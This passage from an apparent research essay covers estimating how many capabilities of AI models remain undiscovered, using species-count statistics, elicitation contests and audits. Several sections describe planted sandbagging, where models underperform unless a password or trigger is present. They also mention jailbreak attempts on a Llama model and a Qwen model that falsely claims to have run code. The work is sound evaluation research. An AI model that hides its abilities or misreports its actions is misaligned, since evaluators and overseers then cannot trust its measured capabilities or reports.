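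The first term is the chance of trapping the species exactly once in two years, the next is the chance of trapping it exactly twice, and so on. Adding up each chance over all species gives the corresponding expected entry in Corbet's table, so the result needs no assumption about which species are common.

For a new trip *t* times as long as the old one, the formula becomes

*tn*₁ − *t*²*n*₂ + *t*³*n*₃ − …

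One more year (*t* = 0.5) gives about 45 new species. Since two more years give 75, the second year would bring only 30.

The formula fails for longer trips because the powers of *t* grow rapidly. For four more years (*t* = 2), it gives 8,388 new species from Corbet's counts. Leaving out the six species he trapped 15 times changes the forecast to minus 188,220. Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014) note in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* that this instability can begin as soon as the new sample is larger than the old one.

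Statisticians can forecast somewhat further ahead by shrinking the later terms. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that these smoothed estimators work for *t* up to roughly the logarithm of the sample size, and that no method can do fundamentally better without further assumptions. Eriksson (2026) explains in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* that forecasts beyond this range must assume a shape for the tail, usually a power law. The number of new species is then *S*[(1 + *t*)^*a* − 1], where *S* is the number of species seen so far and *a* is the share of them seen only once.

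For Corbet's four-year trip, this gives between 130 and 150 new species, depending on how many common species the table leaves out. This is far more plausible than 8,388, but it relies on the power law continuing into a range where Corbet has no data.

Eriksson also distinguishes how much one could discover from how much one will discover. The figure of 75 is a forecast of how many new species Corbet will find in two years. A rough minimum for the number of species still unseen is *n*₁²/(2*n*₂), a formula from ecology that gives 94 here. A company planning a three-month preview needs the forecast, but one about to publish a model's weights should care more about the total, since people can keep searching for as long as they like.

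### Two catalogs that overlap

Another approach needs only two lists. Say one person compiles a catalog of 40 post-release findings and another person, working independently, compiles one of 30, with 12 findings in common. The first catalog contains 12 of the second one's 30 entries, or 40%. If those 30 are a fair sample of everything there is to find, the first catalog has about 40% of the total, which is therefore about 100:

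40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the catalogs contain 58 distinct findings, so about 42 are missing from both. Because the catalogs overlap so little, that estimate has a standard error of about 16. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses the overlap between separate searches to estimate how many useful additions to a prompt the searches haven't yet found.

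Two compilers who read the same forum would share more entries, and an overlap of 24 would halve the estimate to 50. If one compiler covered mathematics and the other hacking, they might share only two findings, and the estimate would rise to 600.

Even when two catalogs are compiled independently, the method will underestimate the total if some findings are much easier to notice than others. Suppose there are 50 well-known abilities that each have a 70% chance of appearing in a given catalog, and 450 obscure ones that each have a 1% chance. Each catalog will have about 40 entries, and about 25 will appear in both. The estimate will be about 64 instead of 500 because the method mostly counts the well-known abilities.

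The existing AI catalogs are poorly suited to this. Tao's wiki page and Ivanisvili and Seven's database both cover AI work on the problems from Bloom's website, and their compilers probably hear about new solutions in the same places.

### How many theorems does a model know?

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied a smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator to language models in a procedure they call KnowSum. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems, including rare ones, with the randomness set fairly high. A program then looked up each name on Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki, discarded names it could not find, and merged names that led to the same page. In the strict version, a name also had to contain the word "theorem". The researchers counted how many theorems had come up once, twice and so on, and used these counts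 to estimate how many more would appear with a hundred times as many queries. They did the same for human diseases, with 3,000 requests for 50 names each.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
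| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

GPT-4o named 702 theorems, or 59% of the 1,189 it was estimated to have learned. It named fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 Turbo but had a higher estimated total. Li and colleagues count this in the method's favor, since GPT-4o should have learned more.

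The paper's best evidence for the method is a test on held-out data. The method estimated how many new theorems the held-out answers contained, using only the remaining answers. Its estimates were close to the actual numbers, even when it used a quarter of the data to predict the other three quarters.

But three quarters is only three times as much as one quarter, while the totals in the table assume a hundred times as much data. The natural logarithm of 600,000, the most names a model could have supplied, is about 13, so a hundredfold extrapolation is far outside the range that the theory supports. Orlitsky and colleagues bound the worst-case squared error of this type of estimator, on a scale where always guessing half the maximum possible number scores 0.25. Ignoring a constant factor, the bound with 600,000 observations is 0.004 for a threefold extrapolation and 0.83 for a hundredfold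 one, which is too large to be useful. The error may be smaller on real data than in the worst case, but Li and colleagues' test can't show that for a hundredfold extrapolation, because it stops at threefold.

Li and colleagues chose a factor of 100 partly because their estimates stopped rising at around 80. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the formula levels off whatever the data. It uses only the theorems that came up at most *k* times, and for *k* = 8, the setting they used for GPT-4o, it approaches

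8*n*₁ − 28*n*₂ + 56*n*₃ − 70*n*₄ + 56*n*₅ − 28*n*₆ + 8*n*₇ − *n*₈

as the extrapolation grows. A theorem that came up once adds 2.7 unseen theorems to a threefold forecast and 7.7 to a hundredfold one, and can never add more than 8. With *k* = 6 the limit would be 6. A model that could go on naming new theorems forever would still get a finite total.

The figure of 702 is therefore more reliable than the figure of 1,189, because 702 is a count and 1,189 depends heavily on the formula. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo also depends heavily on the formula. A forecast for the next 30,000 or 90,000 queries would probably be accurate. For Qwen's diseases, the formula predicts that another 300,000 queries would find nothing new, which is hard to believe.

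### Why a small Llama model beats Claude

It would be very surprising if Llama 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had learned more than six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Part of the gap may come from unequal sample sizes. Claude's most frequent theorem appeared about 5,000 times, and GPT-4o's appeared about 30,000 times. Several of Claude's other frequent theorems also appeared just under 5,000 times, as we would expect if only about 5,000 of its replies were usable. But sample size can't be the main explanation, because DeepSeek-V3's most frequent theorems appeared about 30,000 times and it still produced only 148 different theorems.

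The models differ far more in how much they repeat themselves. Going by the published counts and percentages, DeepSeek-V3 gave about 570,000 usable names and Mistral 7B gave about 17,000, but Mistral 7B's names included five times as many different theorems as DeepSeek-V3's.

Training after the initial text-prediction stage probably explains much of this repetition. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) summarizes evidence that such training narrows a model's outputs and that raising the randomness setting does not restore the variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger models give less varied output than smaller ones after this training but not before it. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reviews earlier studies that likewise found that larger models in a family are often less varied. Size alone can't explain the repetition, though,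 since Llama 70B named more theorems than Llama 3B.

KnowSum therefore measures how many different names a model gives in response to one prompt. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and longer lists raised both the observed count and the estimated total, so the estimated total also depends on the elicitation. They also acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it. The lookup is not very strict, since it accepted "List of Theorems" from Mistral 574 times. A quick check would be to ask Claude to state the theorems that only Llama 3B named. It could probably state most of them.

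The same problem would affect a count of capabilities. If users mostly ask a model for code and email, the reports will keep repeating those two uses, and the estimated number of undiscovered capabilities will be low even if the model can do much more.

### What goes wrong with capabilities

Corbet could assign each butterfly to one species, but capabilities have no such natural boundaries. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* therefore advises testers to define the unit before fitting a curve. Otherwise, two people could look at the same Erdős solutions and disagree about whether the curve is still climbing, because one counts solved problems and the other counts kinds of work.

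Spangher and colleagues show that estimates of how much is left to find can depend heavily on which findings are counted as the same. They looked for short instructions that improve a model's score when added to a prompt, then estimated how many exist. When they merged only closely worded instructions, nearly every one counted as new, and there seemed to be no limit. When they merged more loosely, the same data gave finite estimates, about 191 instructions for one benchmark and 550 for another.

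Their estimates also depended on which model proposed the instructions. For the same benchmark, the estimated total was 337 with a small model and 1,061 with a frontier model. Leaving out one of the search runs moved the 337 to anywhere from 159 to 498. On four of the five benchmarks they checked, instructions found only once were worth more than those found at least three times (2.7 points against 0.4 on one benchmark), so late discoveries may not be small even if they are rare.

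The estimators also assume that people search independently, but users of AI models often copy each other. If 100 independent reports include 30 abilities that only one person has reported, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report describes a new ability is 30%. If one reader then tries each of those 30 abilities and posts the results, there are 130 reports and every ability has been reported at least twice. The estimate drops to zero, even though the repeated reports provide no information about how many abilities remain undiscovered.

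A catalog that lists each finding only once has the opposite problem. Every finding is a singleton, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next one is new is always 100%. A compiler who wants to use these methods has to record rediscoveries and note which were independent.

Mistakes also push the estimate up. Avestimehr and colleagues describe a contamination trap, in which false discoveries overtake true ones as the true ones become harder to find. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 1,000. If 10,000 attempts contain 100 real discoveries, the checker adds about 10 false ones. Later, when 10,000 attempts contain only one real discovery, it still adds about 10 false ones, so the curve keeps rising mostly because of errors. False findings also tend to differ from one another, so they look like rare species. If Corbet had mistaken 20 damaged specimens for new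 species, his forecast should have been 55, not 75.

Copying can change which capabilities people find. In Avestimehr and colleagues' model of a system that retrains on its own accepted output, early discoveries can crowd out alternatives that were just as easy to reach. If each round multiplies an early discovery's advantage over an alternative by e^0.5, the early discovery will be about 148 times as likely as the alternative after ten rounds. The system avoids this if each round also pulls it back toward a fixed, varied source of ideas. The theorem is about retraining, but a community that only tries variations of a popular prompt could plausibly get stuck in a similar way.

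Plotting findings against time adds another distortion. In the invented example at the start, each doubling of effort reveals about six more abilities. If the total effort so far doubles every month, people will find about six new abilities a month and the curve will look straight, even though each hour of searching yields half as much as the month before. If everyone stopped searching after 100 units of effort, the curve would go flat with about 25 of the 80 abilities still undiscovered.

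Bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report software flaws, are a useful comparison. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) found that a person's chance of finding another new bug in the same program falls sharply, and that launching new programs reduces submissions to existing ones. Discoveries about an old AI model would similarly slow as users leave it for a new one.

But *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) gives evidence against the parallel. It found that only a handful of researchers moved between the programs it studied, probably because the programs covered such different software. Switching to another AI model is much easier, so the 2016 result seems the better guide. The 2025 study also found that the vast majority of new researchers never find a bug in a product, which suggests that the number of users is a poor measure of how much searching happens.

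Finally, a new elicitation method can restart the curve. If people spend *t* units of effort with an old method and then *u* units with a new one, the expected number of findings is

*D*(*t*, *u*) = Σᵢ (1 − e^(−*λᵢt* − *μᵢu*)),

where *μᵢ* is the rate at which the new method reveals ability *i*. Data from the old method reveal the *λᵢ* at best, and the new rates could be anything. From GPT-4o's attempts at InterCode-CTF with the original scaffold, no estimator could have predicted how many more exercises it would solve with a better one.

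An extrapolation is reasonable only if the checkpoint, elicitation and definition of a finding stay the same, and someone has recorded the effort and the independent repeats. Even then, it should extend to no more than about twice the existing data, unless a test on held-out data supports going further. A developer with logs of a model's first million conversations could probably forecast the findings in the next million this way, but would have to guess at those over the model's whole lifetime.

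### Does any published curve flatten?

In some narrow kinds of search, gains slow faster than they would under logarithmic growth. Spangher and colleagues ran GEPA, an existing program that searches for better prompts, on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. The score on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, was 40% after 600 calls to the model, 53% after 2,400 and 57% after 16,700. The gain per call was about 26 times smaller in the second interval than in the first, whereas under logarithmic growth it would have been less than six times smaller.

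The plateau at 57% was mostly a limit of GEPA and doesn't show that there was little left to find in Qwen3-8B. Spangher and colleagues' own search method reached 64% with the same number of calls. The shape of the curve also depends a lot on luck, since two other GEPA runs of the same length reached only 41% and 40%.

In one case in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, repeated attempts to get around the safety training of a small Llama model eventually succeeded on every test prompt. The failure rate fell faster than a power law because no tail of hard cases remained. But the list of prompts was fixed, so the result doesn't show whether repeated attempts would also succeed on other requests.

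Adamczewski and Bloom's experiment with GPT-6 Astra is closer to real discovery. The success rate per attempt seems to have fallen from 2.9% in the first round to 1.7% or less in later attempts on the unsolved conjectures, but there were only five solutions in all, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Each of these curves covers only a chosen set of tasks or a single search program. A developer would most like to see a curve of everything the public has found in one released model, plotted against how much people searched. The catalogs of AI discoveries can't be used to plot this curve because they don't record search effort or independent rediscoveries. When public discovery slows for a particular model, it is therefore unclear whether there is less to find or people have just stopped looking.

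## Can discovery be timed in a designed experiment?

An experimenter can tell whether a model has no surprising capabilities left to find or people have just stopped looking, but only by planning the study before the search begins. The start date is then known, nobody can add a task to the list because someone has just solved it, and the searchers log their hours and their failures. Researchers have so far tried parts of this design separately.

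### Palisade's two competitions

In March 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, invited outsiders to enter AI agents in two capture-the-flag events on the security-training site Hack The Box. Petrov and Volkov, who organized the AI side, wanted to see whether competing teams would elicit more capability from AI models than one in-house team.

The first event ran for 48 hours and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), with $7,500 in prizes. It drew 403 teams, most of them human. The second event, a week later, had a more varied set of 62 challenges and over 8,000 human teams, but only two of the AI teams from the first event took part again.

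| Agent | First event, solved of 20 | Second event, solved of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade, with Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | 19 | did not enter |
| Imperturbable | 19 | did not enter |
| Cyagent | 18 | did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | did not enter |
| Palisade, with its own React&Plan agent | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade, with Aider | did not enter | 3 |

Palisade chose the first set of challenges so that React&Plan, an agent developed from its InterCode-CTF work, would solve about half. It solved 70%, and four other agents each solved 95%. Testing only React&Plan would therefore have underestimated what AI could do on these challenges. This is a good reason to have several searchers, although one of the four agents was just Anthropic's Claude Code with a prompt about capture-the-flag exercises.

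Two teams reported how long they had worked on their agents. CAI's developers had worked for about 500 hours and Imperturbable's for only 17, yet both agents solved 19 challenges. The extra hours may still have improved CAI's agent, because only one challenge was left unsolved and a better agent could have solved at most one more. In the second event CAI solved only 32% of the 62 challenges, so a better agent could have scored much higher, but Imperturbable didn't enter. CAI's lead over Palisade in that event is smaller than it looks, because Palisade's software couldn't connect to outside machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 5 of the roughly 21 challenges it could properly attempt, or 24%.

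The contests can't measure elicitation gain, because each team chose its own model. If CAI used a stronger model than Project S1ngularity, the model alone could explain the five-challenge difference. The contests can't measure discovery lag either. The organizers recorded how quickly agents solved each challenge once the event began, but the teams had developed their methods beforehand, with models released at various times.

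Recruitment was harder than Palisade expected. It invited nine startups that sell AI hacking tools, and none took part. One startup it hadn't invited entered, along with a few individuals. Petrov and Volkov propose that sponsors pay for AI tracks at some of the hundreds of such events each year. These elicitation bounties would be cheap, and far more informative if every team had to use the same checkpoint.

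### Many searchers, one checkpoint

OpenAI ran a contest of that kind for gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI launches red teaming* reported that the company announced the $500,000 challenge on August 5, 2025, the day it released the model. The model was fixed and the search began at release, so the contest was nearly ideal for measuring how long after release discoveries are made. However, the participants were looking for vulnerabilities, not for useful things the model could do.

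*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested whether changes to the set-up could improve a fixed checkpoint's score on a fixed compute budget. It used the third AI Mathematical Olympiad, which gave each entry five hours on one graphics processor to answer 50 olympiad-level problems. Nitarach ran the larger open model gpt-oss-120b, took a vote among eight attempts at each problem, and logged every change. Over 21 runs, the unchanged system averaged 39.3 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Nitarach then tried 13 changes to the prompts, the randomness setting or the number of attempts. The best result was 41, from a prompt that had the model write code first, but two more runs with that prompt scored 38 and 34.

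Without the 21 baseline runs and the two repeats, the score of 41 might have been cataloged as an elicitation gain. If none of the 13 changes had an effect, the best of 13 single runs would still score about 42 on average. The experiment could also have missed changes that really did solve one or two more problems, because most changes were tested only once.

The same checkpoint could still score higher, despite the flat result. Nitarach quotes figures from the contest's hosts in which at least one of 20 attempts was right on about 45 or 46 of the problems, and at least one of 100 was right on about 49. The vote discarded many correct answers, so a better way to pick the right one could raise the score by several problems without changing the model.

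### Hiding an ability on purpose

In all these contests, nobody knows the limit of what the model can do. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a hidden ability in a model, so they know exactly what there is to find.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password. The natural measure of success is the share of the gap that the method closes:

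recovered share = [*S*(after elicitation) − *S*(locked)] / [*S*(with password) − *S*(locked)].

If a model scores 10% when locked, 50% with the password and 46% after elicitation, the recovered share is 36/40, or 90%.

Fine-tuning on correct worked answers was very effective. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Worse examples recovered less, no matter how many were used, which seriously limits the method's use for finding abilities beyond those of the people writing the examples.

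Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the model's hidden ability to write and criticize code. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak model, because the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) added an opponent and a time limit. Sandbagging means hiding one's true ability. A red team at AISI and two partner organizations prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a trigger. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by prompting the models, reading transcripts and examining their internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission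 to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on one correct answer from the sandbagged test restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, which is partly why the blue team still did so badly. A rise after fine-tuning doesn't prove that anyone had hidden an ability. Fine-tuning on examples from a test on which the models were not sandbagging did little to restore their performance. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that examples from one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, but examples from a subject outside the locked set were not very effective.

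Later methods need less help. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that supervisors weaker than the model can reliably restore its performance by combining fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity while it runs. The method recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap on three locked models released by other researchers.

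These rates depend as much on the lock as on the method used to open it. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that earlier locks were too easy to open, and they trained a model to resist both prompting and further training.

### Do planted abilities resemble untried ones?

There is good reason to think that planted abilities are easier to recover than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models had specifically practiced the hidden task, so only a simple rule, the lock, held the skill back. A natural ability may be less prominent and depend on context in more complicated ways. In a toy experiment, models that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it afterwards. The Decoder raises a similar concern about the 2026 study of weak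 supervision, and adds that its tasks were short and single-step.

In another respect planted abilities are harder to recover, because the model has been trained to hide them. Nobody had trained GPT-3 to hide its ability to build web pages, so Shameem only had to ask. People searching a locked model know the task and have to find a way past the lock, whereas a released model often has no lock and the difficulty is thinking of the task. A high recovery rate is therefore encouraging for tasks already on testers' lists, but it is almost no help in estimating how long it takes someone to think of a new one.

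Planted abilities also leave out tools and scaffolds, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, so recovery rates say little about gains like GPT-4o's on InterCode-CTF.

Work on ordinary models suggests that the fine-tuning results are not due only to the lock. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, started with models that had only learned to predict text. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between such a model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. Since so few parameters can't store much new knowledge, the model presumably had most of the skill already. *Bits That Count*, from 2026, found that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one. That difference could eventually provide a measurable limit on the "light"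 fine-tuning that counts as elicitation.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, compared planted and natural cases directly, though for behaviors and not abilities. They trained a small fraction of the adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a behavior and measured how quickly the model learned it. Models with a planted behavior learned it faster than models without it. The same was true of a natural behavior in the open model Qwen3.6, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the parameters, Qwen reached 64% of the level it reached with full fine-tuning. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an extensive search had not found in Qwen.

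Planted and natural behaviors responded to the same method, which is mild evidence that they are alike. But Kane and colleagues could test only natural behaviors that someone had already found. The comparison therefore excludes those that are hardest to find, which may also be the least like the planted ones.

### When one model invents the tests for another

An experiment can also automate thinking of the task, a step that experiments with planted abilities skip. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one model, called the scientist, generates tasks for another, called the subject. The scientist receives a random sample of the tasks it has already collected and writes a new one as a short program, with instructions and a way of scoring the answer. It checks how easily the subject handles the task and adjusts the difficulty. The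 scientist discards the task if it is too similar to an earlier one. Otherwise, the subject attempts it several times, and the result is archived as a success or a failure.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the novelty check, ranging from logic puzzles to legal questions. Each task cost about $0.10, so the run would have cost about $500 even if every round cost that much. In a survey, people judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with human judgments (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but they were somewhat too high and less reliable on very difficult tasks.

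One of the published successes shows why the human checks matter. GPT-4o had to identify a solid from its front, side and top views, and it answered that it was a square pyramid, which Lu and colleagues present as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. Read literally, though, the front view is a square 4 units high with a triangle of 3 units on top, while the side view is only 5 units high in total, so no object fits both views.

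The discovery curve had hardly begun to flatten by the end of the run, when about 20% of proposals still passed the novelty check, compared with an average of 27% overall. However, "new" here means new to the archive, and users may have known about the ability for years. The model acting as scientist can also invent variations on a puzzle indefinitely, so a steady supply of new tasks doesn't imply that new abilities are still being found. The count also depends heavily on which model is the scientist. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o in that role, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 new tasks for the same subject.

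The method seems most useful for drawing up a varied list of tasks before people start searching, and less useful for estimating how many abilities a model has.

### Rules for an elicitation experiment

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) is a checklist that the AI Security Institute wrote because its teams' methods were inconsistent and hard to compare. Researchers first choose a baseline and the type of analysis, and run a small pilot. They keep test answers out of the material they use to develop a method. They look for glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try the known prompting techniques before concluding that it can't do a task. Finally, they report the methods that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. This last rule may be the most valuable for a study of discovery, because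 public catalogs almost never include failures.

Guidelines from METR (2024) distinguish spurious failures, which are the tester's fault, from real ones. They allow testers to repair spurious failures whenever they find them. Testers should try to fix real failures on a separate set of development tasks, but not fix any that remain in the final test.

*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score. It also suggests recording every setting tried, including those rejected. The percentages are only a starting point, and they would suit a discovery study badly because a set of 100 tasks would leave only 20 to 30 for the final score, too few to detect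 anything but a large gain.

Researchers should also publish the plan in advance. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, recommends depositing it in a time-stamped repository and allows changes after a pilot if researchers document each one.

### A quarterly study

A feasible study could combine these elements. The numbers below are assumptions, meant to show the scale.

The researchers pick four open-weight checkpoints, such as gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6, and save the exact weights and the software that runs them. They collect 400 tasks, including some in fields that developers rarely train for, and keep the answers private. They use 100 tasks for tuning and 300 for the test. Each quarter, they take the three most promising methods that others have published, using a rule they fixed at the start. They spend up to 80 person-hours adapting each one, which is what Taylor and colleagues'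 blue team had for its training phase. They run the new methods and the original launch method at the same token budgets.

Each quarter requires 24,000 attempts (4 checkpoints × 4 methods × 300 tasks × 5 attempts per task). At an assumed 50 cents each, the attempts cost $12,000 in computation. The 240 hours of adaptation would take one person about six weeks.

Three hundred test tasks would be enough to detect moderate gains. Suppose that 15% of all the tasks are solved only by a new method and 7% only by the old one. The gain is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.7 points on 300 tasks but more than 9 points on 25.

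Running the launch method again each quarter protects against mistaking equipment drift or luck for a discovery. Nitarach cites a finding by Anthropic's engineers that competition for shared hardware alone can shift a benchmark score by about 6 points. To see the effect of luck, suppose the researchers count a task as solved once the model succeeds in three of five attempts. A task on which the model succeeds 30% of the time has a 16% chance of passing in any given quarter and a 76% chance of passing at least once over eight quarters, even if nobody improves the method. The study would then record and date a false discovery. Requiring a second set of five attempts to confirm each pass lowers the eight-quarter chance to about 19%, and the launch method's passes in later quarters give a rough estimate of how many false discoveries remain.

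The result for each task is an interval. If every method fails at six months and one succeeds at nine, the lag is between six and nine months. Tasks that nobody has solved by the end remain in the data as censored observations.

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. One is a fifth checkpoint with a planted ability, which the people adapting the methods can't tell apart from the other four checkpoints. If they fail to recover the planted ability, their failures on the other models are weaker evidence that those models lack the abilities. The other addition is an open-ended search of the same checkpoints for abilities outside the task list, by bounty hunters and by a program like Lu and colleagues'. If the searchers log their hours and independent rediscoveries, statisticians could apply unseen-species estimates to the results.

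The quarterly tests would measure when published methods became good enough for a task, not when an ordinary user would have come across the ability. They would also cover only open-weight models, which are some months behind the best closed models and have different users.

The researchers could get a first result within a few months instead of waiting two years. In December 2026, gpt-oss-120b is 16 months old, and its weights haven't changed since release. The researchers could reconstruct the first five quarters of its curve by applying the methods published in each quarter, in order. The main danger is hindsight, because people now know which methods turned out well. The rule for selecting methods would have to use only information available at the end of each quarter, such as how many people had downloaded a method by then.

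## Why are systematic data scarce?

The strongest models run only on their developers' servers, and developers rarely keep them available for long. Researchers could start studying gpt-oss-120b tomorrow, however, because anyone can keep a copy of its weights.

### Old checkpoints disappear

Under its *Model deprecations* policy, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models but may retire previews with only about two weeks' notice. In the table, months run from the date in each model's identifier, which can be slightly earlier than its release.

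| Model | Date in identifier | Withdrawal | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 |
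| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 |

Kojima and colleagues tested the original GPT-3 about 23 months after its launch. Of the models in the table, only GPT-4o will have lasted that long.

Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer make the discoveries that would otherwise have come later, so the data are permanently truncated. If discovery times are exponential with a mean of three years, outsiders will have found only 28% of a model's abilities when it is withdrawn after a year.

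It also leaves earlier questions unanswered, such as how much of the January 2026 jump in METR's estimate for GPT-5 came from the new tasks. After December 11, outsiders who want to investigate will have to ask OpenAI's sales team about dedicated capacity, which the company says it may offer to some developers.

A developer may remove features that a retest needs while the model is still available. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, and from January 6, 2027 even existing customers won't be able to start new jobs. Light fine-tuning counts as elicitation, so outsiders will lose one of their elicitation methods. The version of Anthropic's programming interface dated October 21, 2026 rejects requests that set the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Anyone repeating an old test that fixed the temperature has to use an earlier version.

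### The name stays and the model changes

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update and reversed it within four days, but the model was called GPT-4o throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites earlier work in which the accuracy, formatting and safety behavior of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months.

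A date in the model's name doesn't always prevent this confusion. When Google released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it began sending requests for the March version to the new one. A launch post quoted in *Discussion of gemini-2.5-pro-05-06* told users of the old model that their requests should switch automatically, so a user in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a thread on Google's developer forum, was not quite fair to call the redirect silent. According to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, Google later redirected the May version too. These details come from forum posts and are uncertain, but someone who tested the "03-25" model in late May probably got the May model.

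OpenAI attaches a code to its replies that is meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months. None of the names, including those with dates, was stable enough to identify one system. However, a new code may reflect only new hardware or serving software, so changes in the code don't necessarily mean that the model changed.

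In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) instead monitored the output of models at 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent a very short prompt, asked for a single token, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible tokens. They found 37 likely changes, 34 of them on open-weight models.

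The high share of open-weight models may only reflect which endpoints report probabilities, but the result means that a hosted copy of an open model can change too. At the provider Nebius, Chauvin and colleagues found 0.9 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random, about 41% of endpoints would go a year without one, and 17% would go two years. The method can't distinguish new weights from new software, but either could shift a later score. Researchers can fully avoid these changes only by running the saved files themselves.

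### Retesting has few sponsors

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January 2026, partly because some were no longer available. Testing is also slow, and an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. Testing all 33 models one after another would take at least 33 to 66 weeks. When METR updated its results in May 2026, it still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record.

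Epoch AI has similar priorities. It tends to test frontier models first, and its coverage of smaller models is spottier, according to a comment under its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. These priorities are sensible, since a government deciding what to do about a new model needs results on that model, but they leave almost nobody with a reason to test the same checkpoint every few months.

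### What developers know and don't publish

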